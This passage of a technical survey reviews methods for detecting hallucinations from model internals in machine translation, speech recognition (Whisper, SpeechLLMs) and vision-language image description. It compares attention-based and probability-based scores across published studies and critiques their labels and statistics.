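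Recent work on internal detectors has largely not tested them on human-annotated translations across many languages. Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025) tested RAUQ on translations that had no hallucination labels. One of their examples is a mistranslation, in which Llama-3.1 8B translated a French phrase about unreleased tracks too literally. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tests a classifier of hidden states in French, Bangla and Amharic, but on translated question-answering data, so the model being checked is not translating. Onyshchuk and colleagues (2026) studied attention layer by layer in the 2022 German-English system.

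Researchers could fill this gap by running an open model on HalloMTBench's source sentences. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small open translation model, hallucinated on 84% of them, which would give more than 4,500 failures on which to compare ALTI+, Seq-Logprob and the attention scores. Researchers can't use the benchmark's own hallucinations directly because they come from closed commercial models.

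## Speech recognition and speech translation

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, once in April 2023 and again in May. The recordings were interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper got most of this right but added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."

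To find such cases, the researchers selected recordings for which the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had transcribed more than the speaker said. They then checked these by hand. Whisper hallucinated on 187 recordings (1.4%) in at least one of the two runs. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any hallucination that is the same in both runs.

Hallucinations were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for speakers without it (1.2%). Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contributed, since 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others. Pauses had a modest effect in a regression that also accounted for aphasia and the number of words. Its coefficients imply that raising the voiceless share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 1.3, while ten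 extra words multiply them by about 1.75. Among speakers with aphasia, the voiceless share averaged 42.4% in recordings with hallucinations and 40.6% in the rest, so pauses alone would make a poor detector.

Whisper improved during 2023, and in December it hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 recordings. Chance can't explain most of this drop, because Whisper had hallucinated on 125 of the recordings in both earlier runs. Services from five other companies produced no comparable hallucinations on the same recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and other systems may fail on different ones.

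Speech recognition models other than Whisper also hallucinate. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, paid annotators to compare the outputs of seven models, three of them from Nvidia, with 3,611 recordings from companies' earnings calls. Each model hallucinated on between 21.4% and 43.8% of the recordings. The researchers chose recordings on which the models disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use. On average, a model's ten most frequent hallucinated phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations. "You", "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common.

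If a recording contains no speech, any text produced from it is a hallucination. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.9% for the same model on another test set, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the choice of sounds. The newer recognisers Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026).

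### Whisper's own checks

Whisper includes three checks that could catch some of these failures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe them as follows:

- **Average log-probability** is the same as Seq-Logprob. A value below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37, counts as too uncertain.
- **Compression ratio** is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with the program gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a ratio above 2.4 suggests a loop.
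- **No-speech probability** is the probability of a special token that marks a segment without speech. Whisper treats a segment as silent if this probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1.

When a transcript fails either of the first two checks, Whisper tries again at a higher temperature, which makes it more likely to choose less probable tokens. Radford and colleagues measured the effect on word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On seven sets of long recordings, the retries did not change the average of 10.6%, and adding the silence rule lowered it to 10.2%.

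The rules can miss confident hallucinations. If Whisper confidently writes "thank you" over silence, the text is not repetitive, its log-probability is high, and the silence rule does not apply because it also requires low confidence.

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański et al., 2026) tested the checks on Whisper large-v3's transcripts of the earnings calls. A logistic regression using all three had an F1 score of 23.6%. A small neural network that read the vectors inside Whisper's decoder had an F1 score of 62.1% and a ROC AUC of 0.850. F1 depends on the choice of threshold, and the paper does not report an AUC for the three checks, so part of the difference may come from that choice.

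The decoder vectors contain information about hallucinations, but the network may not be measuring use of the audio. In cross-validation, the AUC was 0.861 with the output of the cross-attention blocks, where the audio enters the decoder, and 0.875 with the output of the self-attention blocks, which handle the text already written. The network may have learned to recognise difficult recordings or typical hallucinated phrases instead.

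Simpler classifiers of this kind also work to some extent. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) used the decoder's vector at the end of the transcript to separate good transcripts from badly degraded ones, with 83.6% accuracy on one dataset. When Barański and colleagues trained such a classifier on their earnings calls, its F1 score was 53.1% on other calls but 72.4% on speech mixed with other sounds. They conclude that natural hallucinations are harder to detect than artificial ones, but F1 also rises with the share of positives, and the published figures imply that about 46% of the artificial examples were hallucinations, compared with about 15% of the natural ones.

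### What changes when the source is audio

Audio produces far more source positions than text. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, note that speech inputs are generally about ten times as long as the corresponding text, even though most models shorten them before processing. The models in their study represent the sound once every 10 milliseconds and then cut the number of positions to a quarter. Ten seconds of speech becomes 250 positions, while its transcript might have 40 tokens.

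Some scores designed for text fail when a recording has many more source positions than the output has tokens. Attn-ign-SRC, for example, is the share of source positions that receive less than 0.2 attention in total. If the model spreads its attention evenly over 250 positions while writing 40 tokens, each position receives 40 / 250 = 0.16. The score is then 1, the value that most strongly indicates a hallucination, even though the model has attended to every part of the recording.

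Many positions in the audio input contain silence, breathing or background noise, which a correct transcript leaves out. A stretch of audio that has little influence on the output may therefore just be a pause, whereas in text translation such a stretch suggests an omission, because most source words should influence the output.

Words appear in a transcript in the order the speaker says them, so in some attention heads the weight moves steadily forward through the audio. It forms a diagonal when plotted with audio on one axis and text on the other. This pattern can help a detector, because a backward jump would be suspicious in a transcript. Such a jump would be normal in a translation that changes the word order, for instance when a German verb at the end of a clause has to come much earlier in English.

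Papi and colleagues tested how well cross-attention shows which parts of the audio matter. They compared it with a method that repeatedly masks random parts of the audio and measures how the predicted probabilities change. The models were encoder-decoders trained on English and Italian. The table shows the correlation between the two after averaging attention over all heads and layers.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model |
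|---|---|---|
| English transcription | 0.633 | 0.621 |
| English to Italian translation | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.544 |
| Italian to English translation | 0.485 | 0.492 |

For each source language, attention correlated less strongly with the input's relevance in translation than in transcription. Squaring these correlations gives the proportion of variance that a linear relationship explains, which is between 24% and 40%. Papi and colleagues interpret correlations like these as meaning that attention accounts for about half of the input's relevance, but an unsquared correlation doesn't measure a proportion.

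Masking is much slower than reading attention weights. For the smallest model tested, masking took about 27 hours to analyse roughly three hours of English speech, which the model could transcribe in two and a half minutes. Attention is therefore attractive for a detector that has to work while people wait, even if it is an incomplete guide.

### Four attention scores for SpeechLLMs

Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov designed attention scores for SpeechLLMs, which have no separate cross-attention. In their 2026 paper, they tested two such models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. Each model receives $N$ audio tokens and a short text prompt, then writes the transcript. For one attention head, let $a_{t,i}$ be the weight on position $i$ at step $t$.

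AudioRatio compares the total attention on the audio with the total on the target prefix:

$$\text{AudioRatio}_t = \frac{\sum_{i\in\text{audio}} a_{t,i}}{\sum_{i\in\text{audio}} a_{t,i} + \sum_{i\in\text{prefix}} a_{t,i}}$$

AudioRatio leaves out the prompt, which contains only instructions. Unlike the lookback ratio, it sums attention over tokens rather than averaging it, so it depends on the lengths of the audio and the text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 250 audio tokens and the prefix, AudioRatio is 0.96 when the prefix has 10 tokens and 0.86 when it has 40.

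AudioConsistency is the Pearson correlation between the audio weights at two successive steps:

$$\text{AudioConsistency}_t = r\big(a_{t,1:N},\ a_{t-1,1:N}\big)$$

AudioEntropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention over the audio. It first rescales the audio weights so that they add up to one:

$$\text{AudioEntropy}_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat a_{t,i}\log \hat a_{t,i}, \qquad \hat a_{t,i} = \frac{a_{t,i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_{t,k}}$$

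TextEntropy applies the same calculation to the text tokens of the input.

Suppose a head gives four audio tokens weights of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and gives the prefix and the prompt 0.10 each. AudioRatio is 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 and AudioEntropy is 0.82. At the next step, the head gives the most weight to the second audio token, with weights of 0.10, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05. The ratio and entropy are unchanged, but AudioConsistency is −0.16. If the weights had stayed the same, AudioConsistency would have been 1.

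AudioConsistency is similar to the staticity score of Xu and colleagues, but uses attention instead of LRP. Waldendorf and colleagues chose AudioConsistency after seeing heads lose their diagonal pattern during hallucinations. In their example from layer 25 of Voxtral-3B, attention returns to the beginning of the audio and stays there. The score is less useful for heads that always attend to the beginning, which an attention sink would cause.

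The researchers average each score over all steps, which gives one number per head. Qwen-2-Audio has 1,024 heads and Voxtral-3B has 960. The researchers then train a logistic regression to weight these numbers, using 40,000 recordings of European Parliament speeches in English, German, French and Spanish from the VoxPopuli dataset.

As with the lookback ratio, the regression can give a head a positive or negative weight. Waldendorf and colleagues ranked the heads by the absolute size of their weights. Their results therefore show that attention patterns predict hallucinations, but not that hallucinating models neglect the audio.

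### Labels from reference transcripts

Training these classifiers took tens of thousands of labelled examples, far more than the researchers could annotate by hand. They labelled most of them automatically by comparing each output with a reference transcript. The comparison used word error rate and a score from SHALLOW, a benchmark that Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*.

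SHALLOW divides transcription errors into four scores, all of which need a reference transcript:

- **Lexical fabrication** is normally $0.5\,r_i + 0.3\,r_s + 0.2\,r_d$, where the terms are the proportions of inserted, substituted and deleted words.
- **Phonetic fabrication** is the average of three measures of how different the two texts sound.
- **Morphological error** gives a weight of 0.4 to differences in sentence structure and 0.6 to mistakes in grammar, spelling and punctuation.
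- **Semantic error** gives a weight of 0.25 to differences in meaning between short runs of words and 0.75 to differences between the whole sentences.

For example, if the output adds "with magical stones" to "They are playing chess outside", three of its eight words are insertions. The lexical score is 0.5 × 3/8, or 0.19.

Koudounas and colleagues used the four SHALLOW scores to compare twelve models. Phi-4-Multimodal-Instruct had the lowest average word error rate, at 12.07%, but Nvidia's Parakeet, at 12.54%, did better on all four scores. The scores rise and fall together when word error rates are between 10% and 30%, with correlations above 0.80. In very poor transcripts the correlations weaken, and some turn negative.

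The benchmark's name is misleading, because many of the errors it measures are not hallucinations. When Phi-4 transcribed "i can not rotate my neck" as "i can rotate my neck", the semantic score was 0.61, but this error, though dangerous, is an omission. Writing "cat" for "cut" scored 0.56, but the model had only confused two similar sounds. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, distinguish such phonetic errors from hallucinations, which are unrelated to the source in both sound and meaning. The boundary can be unclear, because the language patterns a model has learned also affect its phonetic errors. *MondegreensEval* tests this with 190 pairs of phrases that sound almost the same but have different meanings.

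Waldendorf and colleagues counted an output as a hallucination if its word error rate and semantic error added up to more than 0.7. They chose this threshold using 1,950 English and German VoxPopuli outputs that they had annotated by hand, including 142 hallucinations. On this sample the rule had a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 0.443, so it would find about 63 of the 142 hallucinations, with one or two false alarms. It would count the other 79 as good outputs, so a detector that correctly flagged one of them would be marked wrong. The hallucinations used to train the classifiers were also mostly severe cases.

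The precision may also be lower on other recordings. In one of SHALLOW's published examples, a model wrote "i feel light headed" for "i feel lightheaded". Splitting one word in this three-word sentence produces a word error rate of 0.67 and a semantic error of 0.085. The total is 0.75, enough to count as a hallucination. Waldendorf and colleagues used multilingual versions of the semantic models, so their total might differ slightly. Parliamentary speech probably contains few sentences this short, but their second test set, CALLHOME, consists of telephone conversations, and some utterances have only two words. The rule labelled 20.6% of Qwen-2-Audio's CALLHOME outputs as hallucinations, and some of these may be minor errors in short utterances.

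Reference transcripts can also be wrong. Barański and colleagues had annotators compare outputs with the audio rather than with the transcripts, and the annotators often found mistakes in the transcripts. If a reference stops early, a correct transcription of the remaining words looks like invented text.

### Clean speech and noisy calls

The next table gives PR-AUC for the two SpeechLLMs. The first row is the PR-AUC from guessing, and the last row uses the 75 strongest heads for each of the four scores.

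| Detector | Qwen-2-Audio, parliament | Qwen-2-Audio, calls | Voxtral-3B, parliament | Voxtral-3B, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Mean entropy | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| RAUQ | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| AudioRatio | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| All four scores | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

On the parliamentary speeches, which resemble the training data, the attention measures did clearly better than the probability scores. The difference was largest for Voxtral-3B, where AudioRatio scored 0.67 and mean entropy scored 0.44. At the classifier's threshold, AudioRatio caught 61% of the labelled hallucinations with a precision of 68%.

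One German example suggests why attention might help. According to the reference, the speaker thanked a commissioner and a minister, Herr Löger. Voxtral-3B instead wrote a greeting to the president, the commissioner and the "dear members of the European Parliament". The training data contain many such greetings, so the model could write one with confidence. The mean entropy was 0.09, about average for this dataset. An entropy detector missed the error, but the attention classifier caught it.

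Part of AudioRatio's advantage could come from the lengths of the audio and the text. Jasiński and colleagues found that characters per second was the best single detector among text features that need no reference, with a ROC AUC of 0.682. A high value means the model wrote more than anyone could have said in that time. AudioRatio tends to fall as the text gets longer, so a classifier could also learn from it that the text is too long for the audio. Waldendorf and colleagues could have easily checked this by including a length measure among their baselines, but they did not.

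On the telephone calls, attention no longer had a clear advantage. For Qwen-2-Audio, mean entropy and perplexity did better than the attention classifiers. For Voxtral-3B, the classifier using all four scores was only slightly ahead of mean entropy (0.61 against 0.59). Waldendorf and colleagues attribute the stronger results of the probability scores to noise and overlapping speakers, which make the model less certain. The labels may also have contributed. If many of the labelled hallucinations on the calls are really misheard words, uncertainty measures should detect them well. That would also help explain why Whisper's log-probability was so little help on the earnings calls, where the annotators had excluded mishearings.

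The Qwen-2-Audio classifiers produced many false alarms on the calls. Depending on the choice of heads, they flagged between 67% and 79% of the outputs, though only about 21% were labelled as hallucinations. They caught at least 95% of these, but with a precision of 25% to 29%.

Most of this failure comes from the threshold. Suppose that on clean speech a classifier gives good outputs scores of 0.1 to 0.4 and hallucinations 0.6 to 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If noise raises every score by 0.3, good outputs score 0.4 to 0.7 and hallucinations 0.9 to 1.0. The old threshold now flags many good outputs, but a threshold of 0.8 would still separate the two groups. The real ranking was not perfect, but its PR-AUC of 0.59 to 0.61 was far better than the 0.21 expected from guessing. A user with some labelled calls could therefore choose a new threshold without retraining the classifier.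 The entropy detector also needed a new threshold, since it flagged 38% of the outputs.

The threshold is probably only part of the explanation, because the classifiers' ranking also seems to have been worse on the calls. Waldendorf and colleagues conclude that the features still carry information, since PR-AUC was about the same on the calls as on the speeches. But guessing would score 0.21 on the calls and only 0.03 on the speeches, so a similar PR-AUC is a smaller improvement over guessing on the calls.

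Using fewer heads made the classifiers more robust. For Voxtral-3B, the researchers kept only the 99 features that remained useful in at least four of five partial training runs. PR-AUC fell slightly on the parliamentary speeches, from 0.68 to 0.66, but rose on the calls from 0.61 to 0.64, the highest of any detector on that model. Of the 99 features, 39 were AudioRatio heads, 36 were AudioConsistency heads, and only four were TextEntropy heads. With as few as five heads, no attention score clearly beat perplexity.

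### From transcription to translation

Waldendorf and colleagues then applied the classifiers trained on transcription to speech translation, using 4,613 recordings that the same two models translated between English and German, French or Spanish. PR-AUC was 0.15 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.08 for Voxtral-3B, compared with 0.05 for random guessing. The classifiers flagged 90% of Qwen-2-Audio's translations and 84% of Voxtral-3B's. A new threshold could reduce the number of flagged translations, but it wouldn't improve the classifiers' poor ranking of them.

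The attention weights still contained useful information about translations. New classifiers trained on about 17,000 translated recordings reached 0.44 for both models, while the best probability-based or earlier attention score reached 0.25 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.17 for Voxtral-3B. The old classifiers had apparently relied on the wrong heads for translation or weighted them incorrectly. The next table shows how many of the 50 strongest heads for transcription were also among the 50 strongest for translation.

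| Score | Qwen-2-Audio | Voxtral-3B |
|---|---|---|
| AudioRatio | 22% | 18% |
| AudioConsistency | 32% | 26% |
| AudioEntropy | 10% | 8% |
| TextEntropy | 14% | 14% |

Two random selections of 50 heads from about 1,000 would share only 5%, so the overlap is small but not negligible. It may understate what the tasks have in common, because when several heads behave alike, a regression can choose one for transcription and another for translation. AudioConsistency had the greatest overlap, although a translation does not have to follow the order of the speech. All the language pairs were European, so much of the word order may have been similar.

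The definition of a hallucination also differed between the tasks. For translation, the researchers labelled as hallucinations the 5% of outputs with the lowest scores from xCOMET, an automatic quality measure. This rule labels 5% of outputs as hallucinations even if the model produces none, and it probably includes many ordinary mistranslations. The failure to transfer may therefore come from different attention patterns, different labels or both. Using human labels for both tasks would separate these explanations.

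### Source contribution in speech models

Few studies seem to have tested ALTI+ or LRP on speech models. Ferrando and colleagues developed ALTI+ on text translation, and Papi and colleagues report that most attribution research on speech-to-text models works by changing the input and observing the effect on the output. ALTI+ would also need extending for many speech encoders, because its equations for attention blocks don't cover the convolutional layers that combine neighbouring moments of sound. It is therefore largely untested whether hallucinated transcripts have a low source contribution in the sense used for translation.

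The nearest equivalent comes from Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*. They replace the audio of a single word with silence and measure how much less probable the word becomes. If the word has $K$ tokens $b_t$, $x$ is the original recording and $\tilde{x}$ the edited one, their score is

$$\text{AEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, x)}{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, \tilde{x})}$$

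where AEC stands for acoustic evidence contribution and $b_{<t}$ is the correct transcript up to that token. It resembles the contrastive log-probability from *HalOmi*, but removes one word from the source instead of all of it. If a one-token word has a probability of 0.90 with its audio and 0.60 without, the ratio is 1.5 and the AEC is 0.41. Sailor and colleagues call the contribution low if the ratio is 2 or less.

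The experiments covered Whisper and five other models on audiobooks, talks and meetings. Averaged over the three datasets, between 33% and 49% of correctly recognised single words had a low contribution, depending on the model. When words were removed from the recordings, the models still wrote 76% to 83% of those in the lowest fifth by AEC, compared with about 1% of those in the highest fifth, so they could often supply a missing word from its context. The share of low-contribution words had almost no correlation with word error rate, which suggests that this ability was not a sign of poor recognition.

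A detector that flagged every word with little support from its own audio would therefore flag at least a third of the correct words. Source contribution could still work as a detector for whole transcripts, because a model that predicts one word from context gets that context from the rest of the recording. A hallucinated sentence might get little support from any part of the audio. AEC can't test this, because it needs the correct transcript and the time at which the speaker says each word, and an invented word has no such time.

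## Image description

Object hallucination occurs when a vision-language model names an object that is absent from the image. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes a kitchen and mentions a microwave that isn't there. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several internal signs of such errors, but they disagree about the most obvious one, which is that the model attends less to the image when it hallucinates an object.

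### From patches to tokens

A vision encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. A projector then converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5, the model in most of the experiments below, uses a grid of 24 by 24 patches, so it has 576 image tokens. The image tokens come between a short system message and the user's request, and the model writes its description after the request. Because the model is decoder-only, it divides its attention among the system message, the image tokens, the request and the target prefix.

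Researchers can plot the attention from an output word to each image token as a heatmap over the picture. The heatmap is approximate because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches of the image, much as a translation encoder mixes information between words. MiniGPT-4 condenses the picture into 32 tokens that don't correspond to patches, so a score based on the heatmap's shape would not apply to it.

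### Labelling invented objects

The usual way to label object hallucinations is a 2018 method called CHAIR. It looks for object words in a description and checks them against a list of the objects that people have marked in the image. Most studies use COCO, an image collection annotated with 80 categories of object. CHAIR also gives two overall rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{descriptions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

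Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured hallucination rates of 15.6% and 53.0% for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5. Hallucinations are therefore far more common in image descriptions than in translations between well-resourced languages, and researchers can collect thousands of natural ones automatically.

CHAIR misses many errors. If a description calls a red car blue, or says that a man standing beside a horse is riding it, every object passes the check. An invented fireplace passes too, because COCO has no category for fireplaces. CHAIR also counts a real object as a hallucination if the annotators overlooked it.

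CHAIR also doesn't distinguish between objects the model invented and objects it misidentified. In translation, Guerreiro and colleagues didn't count failed attempts to translate something in the source as hallucinations, and some speech researchers don't count misheard words. Calling a lampshade a bowl is a similar mistake, but CHAIR labels it a hallucination.

Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, cover more kinds of error. Their dataset has 155,953 short answers, statements and captions, with labels on individual words for wrong objects, attributes, relations and scenes. GPT-4 inserted the errors into correct texts. For example, it changed a shelf to a "glass shelf" where the picture also contained a glass window. The dataset is useful for training external detectors, such as the separate model Park and colleagues trained on it, but less suitable for testing internal detectors, which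 need to examine a model while it makes its own mistakes.

Another benchmark, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in this image?" Half of the questions are about absent objects, some of them chosen because they often appear alongside objects in the picture.

### Less attention to the image

Jiang and colleagues add up the attention that a head gives to all $n$ image tokens when the model predicts an object word $y$. They call this the visual attention ratio:

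$$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(\ell,h)}_i$$

where $A^{(\ell,h)}_i$ is the weight on image token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Their detector, the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR), averages this over the $H$ heads in each layer and adds up the results for layers 5 to 18:

$$\text{SVAR} = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y)$$

They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 2,000 COCO images in detail, which gave 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words. The average SVAR was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones. Dividing by the 14 layers gives the average share of attention on the image, which is easier to compare across models:

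| Model | Layers | Share on the image, real objects | Share on the image, hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 12% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 11% | 8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3–14 | 19% | 14% |
| Shikra | 3–13 | 53% | 49% |

The difference has the same direction in all four models. The p-values are tiny, partly because there were thousands of words. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. If both groups are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to a ROC AUC of 0.74, the same value Jiang and colleagues measured. SVAR would therefore rank a random hallucinated object as more suspicious than a random real one about three times in four.

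A trained classifier did much better with the same attention weights. Jiang and colleagues gave a small neural network each head's share separately instead of the average over heads. Its AUC was 0.90 with either layers 5 to 18 or layers 0 to 4, 0.87 with layers 19 to 26, and 0.84 with the last five. The middle layers are therefore less special than the paper's title suggests. Averaging over heads seems to lose more information than choosing the wrong layers.

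### Leaning on the text already written

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, look at the target prefix instead, which they call the "prelim". They suggest that a model that can't get enough from the image infers new objects from what it has already written. Their Prelim Attention Score is the average share of attention that the heads in one layer give to the prefix:

$$\text{PAS}(y_k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{prefix}} A^{(\ell,h)}_{k,j}$$

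A high value is a sign of hallucination. By default, they use the model's first layer, which gave the best results.

Across three models and two image collections, PAS had an average AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.803 for SVAR. Most of the difference comes from Shikra, for which PAS scored about 0.12 higher on both collections. On COCO images, PAS scored only 0.03 higher for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.02 lower for MiniGPT-4.

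These results are weaker evidence for reliance on earlier text than they appear. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the prefix had an AUC of 0.842, but low attention to the image reached 0.841, low attention to the instructions 0.839, and low attention to the marker that begins the sequence 0.831. Because low attention to a meaningless marker works almost as well, the detector may be measuring something that affects all four shares of attention.

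The word's position in the description is one candidate, because a growing prefix takes attention from everything else. With 600 tokens of image and instructions and evenly spread attention, the prefix's share would rise from 3% after 20 one-token words to 14% after 100. Hallucinations also become more common later in a description. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 8.0% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B named were hallucinated when it had to stop after 64 tokens, and 15.5% when it could write 128. If the second half of the longer descriptions named as many objects as the first, about 23% of those later objects were hallucinated. A detector that only counted words would therefore have some success, but Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include such a detector.

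Using the first layer makes this explanation more plausible. Each head in that layer attends using a query computed from a single token and its position. That token has not yet received any information from the image, so the query can't reflect a failure to understand the picture.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tested their theory without attention weights, by comparing the model's prediction with its average prediction for other images. The best version of this test had an average AUC of 0.822, which supports the idea that hallucinated words depend less on the particular image. Reliance on the prefix can't explain every hallucination, though, because a model that answers "yes" to a POPE question about an absent object hasn't yet written anything to rely on.

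### Scattered attention and mismatched patches

A total says nothing about where in the image the attention goes. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, argue that a word for a real object should have a specific region to match, whereas a hallucinated word may draw a little attention from many unrelated patches. They measure this with an attention dispersion score (ADS), which they compute for each layer as follows:

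1. Average the attention over the heads and keep the 10% of patches with the most.
2. Group neighbouring patches and discard very small groups, which may be attention sinks.
3. Add up the attention in the remaining groups, which gives $m$.
4. Compute the entropy of the attention over the other 90% of patches, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which gives $\hat H$.
5. Combine the two: $\text{ADS} = (1-m)\,\hat H$.

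If the groups hold 60% of the attention and the entropy is 0.8, the ADS is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they hold 20% and the entropy is 0.95, the ADS is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is more suspicious.

As written, the formula doesn't rescale the weights before computing $m$. If a head doubles its attention to every patch, $m$ doubles and ADS falls, although the attention is just as scattered as before. ADS therefore depends on the amount of image attention as well as how scattered it is.

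Their second score, cross-modal grounding consistency (CGC), compares content. It takes the model's internal vector for the object word, $h$, and the vector for each patch, $v_p$, and averages the cosine similarities of the best-matching patches:

$$\text{CGC} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{top }k}\frac{h\cdot v_p}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v_p\rVert}$$

A low value means that no region resembles the word in content, wherever the model attended.

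Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on both scores from every layer, using descriptions of 4,000 COCO images and keeping a tenth of the images for testing. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.88 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B. SVAR had AUCs of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.87 for the same three models, respectively.

The advantage seems much smaller in the supplementary results, where a classifier based on SVAR's features reached 0.85, 0.88 and 0.86 on what appear to be the same three models. Adding ADS and CGC raised these to 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. The shape and content of attention seem to add information, but a classifier using only the amount of attention already detects most of what the combined classifier can.

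### Equal attention, different content

Wang and colleagues dispute the claim that the amount of attention to the image distinguishes real objects from hallucinated ones. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images, used CHAIR to label the objects it mentioned as real or hallucinated, and measured attention to the image in layers 20 to 27, where it is strongest. They found no systematic difference in average attention between the two groups, and in both, attention was concentrated on specific regions of the image.

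The content of those regions differed. Wang and colleagues read it with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an internal vector to see which word it is closest to. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", it was attending to patches that decoded to pieces of words such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a cell phone, it was attending to a blurry patch on the ground that didn't decode to anything like a phone.

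Another of their cases is a round, ceramic-looking area that leads the model to write "bowl". To see how the different scores would treat such a case, suppose that the area is really the base of a lamp. The numbers and decoded words here are invented for illustration:

| | "Chair", a real chair | "Bowl", really a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the image | 40% | 40% |
| Where it goes | Mostly the chair | Mostly the lamp base |
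| Words decoded from the top three patches | chair, seat, wood | lamp, white, round |

The model attended to the relevant part of the picture, the lamp base, but named it wrongly. The amount of attention is normal, and so is its shape, because nearly all of it falls on one compact region. Detecting the error requires comparing the word with what the picture shows. An attribution method would probably also attribute much of the output to the image, since the lamp base prompted the word. As with Xu and colleagues' misspelled sources, the source influences the output without supporting it.

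Such cases may be common. When Wang and colleagues hid the patches that the model had attended to, roughly two-thirds of the hallucinations disappeared. They attribute the ones that disappeared to ambiguous parts of the image, and the rest to expectations from context, such as expecting a microwave in a kitchen. If they are right, many object hallucinations are more like mistranslations than like the sentence about friendly hotel staff.

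Their detector takes the three image tokens with the most attention in layers 20 to 27, decodes each with the logit lens, and flags the object word if the decoded words don't match it or a near-synonym. It needs thresholds but no training. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR and 0.62 for a score based on output probability. A third method, which looks for the object word in all image tokens, also scored 0.68. Attention therefore seems useful for choosing which tokens to decode, even if the total amount of attention is a poor indicator of hallucination.

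The F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tested objects were hallucinated. Flagging every object would score 0.33 if a fifth were hallucinated and 0.67 if half were, in which case SVAR would be almost useless.

### Layers, heads and position

The two findings about the amount of attention come from the same model and do not contradict each other, because one is a difference in one range of layers and the other is the lack of a difference in the next range. Jiang and colleagues number the first layer 0, whereas Wang and colleagues call the last of the 32 layers "32", so Wang and colleagues' layers 20 to 27 are apparently Jiang and colleagues' 19 to 26. These start immediately after the range used for SVAR.

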